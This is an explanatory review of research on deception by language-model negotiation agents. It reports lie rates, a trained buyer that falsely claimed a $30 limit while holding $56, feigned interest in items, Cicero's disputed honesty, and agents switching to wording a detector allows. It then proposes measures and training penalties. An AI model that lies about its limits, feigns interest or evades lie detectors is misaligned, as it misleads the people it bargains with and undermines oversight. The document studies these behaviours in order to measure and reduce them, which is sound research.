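Zhu and colleagues also gave each model a planner that tracked the negotiation and set goals and tactics for every round. The planner had no consistent effect on honesty. Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. Planning before writing therefore doesn't make an agent honest by itself, and the content of the plan matters more.

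The researchers had not trained any of these 13 models to bargain. The trained cologne buyer from Liu and colleagues clearly gave a false limit: it had $56 to spend but claimed it could go no higher than $30. Its private reasoning described the final offer as a way to create a "strong pressure point". Liu and colleagues present this as skilled persuasion and don't discuss whether it was honest. This is again a single conversation, and without the rate of such claims before and after training, it can't show that training made them more common.

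### Measuring what the listener believes

Instead of judging the speaker's words, Abdulhai and colleagues measure what they do to the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs at the end of a conversation with those at the start:

R = (1/n) × (|φ − b<sub>n</sub>| − |φ − b<sub>0</sub>|)

Here φ is the list of the facts' true values, each 0 or 1, and b is the list of probabilities the listener assigns to those facts. The bars mean the total gap between the two lists, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. A positive result means the listener ended up further from the truth. In practice, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs.

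Twenty annotators rated a total of 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with a count of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. The choice of measure can change which task appears most deceptive. Of the four tasks, DealOrNoDeal had the highest share of messages marked as deceptive, at 39.5%, but the lowest belief misalignment.

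Feigned interest shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the person in the 2017 dialogue at first thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent values each type of item. The later probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Books | Hats | Ball | Total gap from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the agent (0 = none, 1 = some) | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Belief at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
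| After the agent asks for all but the ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| After the agent asks only for the hats | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Over these two messages, belief misalignment is (0.5 − 1.5) / 2, or −0.5, so the speaker appears informative and honest. The total gap falls even after the misleading request, because the person learns the truth about the hats and the ball. The concession then removes most of the false belief about the books. To detect the tactic, a researcher would have to track beliefs about each fact separately, including in the middle of the conversation.

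### A count from the record of moves

A simpler measure is possible for DealOrNoDeal because the designers know what every item is worth to the agent. The following is a proposal, not a method taken from these studies:

1. Select the negotiations in which at least one type of item is worth nothing to the agent.
2. Count those in which the agent asks for such an item and later leaves it to the partner, in a new proposal or in the final deal.
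3. Divide the count by the number of negotiations selected.
4. Do the same for people and for the supervised model, using the same pools and values where possible.
5. Repeat the count for items worth 1 point.

The fifth step helps distinguish feigned interest from high opening bids. Suppose the trained agent asks for and then drops worthless items in 30% of negotiations and one-point items in 28%, while the supervised model does so in 15% and 14%. The trained agent has probably just learned to open higher. If its figures were instead 30% and 14%, it would be treating worthless items as something to trade away, which is much stronger evidence of feigned interest.

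Of the three dialogues from Lewis and colleagues described above, the one with the two hats would count. The one with the worthless balls would be selected but not counted, and the third would not be selected because every item had some value to the agent. About 200 negotiations for each model would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 10% for the supervised model and 20% for the trained agent.

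The count depends on reading proposals correctly, and it would miss claims made outside proposals, such as when the person in an earlier dialogue opened by saying they loved reading, although the books were worth nothing to them. The count also can't show that the tactic works. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two openings, one asking for the hats and books and the other for the hats alone, and let the same agent continue from there. If the first opening earned the agent no more, its request for the books would be unnecessary but harmless.

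For price games, the equivalent is to compare an agent's stated limit with its true one, as suggested earlier. Where the true limit isn't available, a program can count how often an agent calls an offer final and then improves it. That count would miss the cologne buyer's false claim, because the seller accepted $30 and the buyer never had to go higher.

### Penalizing false claims

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a program detects a lie. The penalty must be larger if the detector misses more lies. Suppose the cologne buyer would have paid $35 without its false claim. Its reward would then have been 0.64 instead of 0.79, so the lie added about 0.15. If the detector catches 80% of such lies, any penalty above 0.19 makes lying unprofitable on average, but if it catches only 40%, the penalty has to be above 0.38.

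A larger penalty increases the harm from false alarms. If the penalty is 0.38 and the detector wrongly flags one honest statement in ten, each honest claim about a limit carries an average penalty of 0.038. An agent may then stop making such claims, even when a true one would help both sides. It may also switch to wording the detector allows, such as saying $30 feels like a fair price.

Efstathiou and Lemon's results show that the effect of a penalty depends on which claims it covers. Their penalty applied to every claim, so it gave the program no incentive to choose true ones. But penalizing only false claims would have had little effect on the program that won 59% of its games, because nearly all of its claims were true. Removing the claims from its list of moves would have worked, but would have lowered its win rate by about 10 percentage points.

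In DealOrNoDeal, a designer could similarly forbid the agent from asking for items that are worth nothing to it. Leaving these items out loses the agent no points directly, but it reveals more about the agent's preferences, since the partner can infer that the agent values everything it asks for. With a cooperative partner, this would speed up a good trade. A demanding partner could use the information to withhold an item the agent wants, such as a hat.

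### Training for accurate beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues used their measure as a training reward. The task was to persuade a buyer to attend a house showing, with the seller knowing the true features of the house. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
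| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning cut belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard chat version. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of performance, but the average task reward was about a quarter lower. Imitating filtered conversations achieved nearly two thirds of that reduction with almost no loss of reward, so it may be the better choice for many uses. Simply instructing a model to be truthful was unreliable, as the score of 0.75 shows.

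The same measure served as the reward and the test, so part of the improvement could come from learning what influences the language model that estimates beliefs. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would help rule this out.

A more basic problem with using this reward in bargaining is that it would encourage a buyer to reveal its budget, because belief misalignment falls whenever the listener learns something true. A buyer may reasonably keep its budget secret, though the seller of a house has no right to hide that the house lacks a garage. Before its training, the cologne buyer revealed its $56 budget and paid all of it.

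A reward for bargaining could instead penalize only increases in the gap, measured separately for each fact. Silence about the budget would then incur no penalty. In the worked example, the request for the books would incur a penalty of 0.4, because it moved the person's belief about the books from 0.5 to 0.9, and the later concession wouldn't cancel it. Extreme opening prices would also incur a penalty if the other side took them seriously. Designers would have to decide whether to allow these as a normal part of haggling.

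### Tying the words to the planned move

A system with separate components can also check that each message matches the move the policy chose. After the generator writes a sentence, the parser can turn it back into an act, and the system can discard the sentence if that act differs from the policy's choice. This check would catch a message that named the wrong price and, with a richer parser, a promise of free delivery that the policy never made.

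Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, is a well-known example of this approach. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then move their pieces at the same time, so they can break their promises. Cicero's planner works out intended moves, and its language model writes messages to fit them. Its honesty is disputed. Liu and colleagues describe it as using language to negotiate shared plans and coordinate with other players, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues cite it as an example of deception that arose unintentionally from strategic planning.

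A program whose messages match its plans can still harm an ally who relies on them. It can promise support that it plans to give, then switch to a better move a turn later. The promise was sincere when the program sent it, but the ally is still worse off. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the planner penalize moves that break earlier promises, or require the program to announce the change.

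The check also doesn't detect a misleading plan. If a bargaining policy proposes taking the books and hats, a generator that asks for them passes the test, even if the proposal is misleading. An offer falsely presented as final also passes, unless the act records the agent's real limit alongside the stated one.
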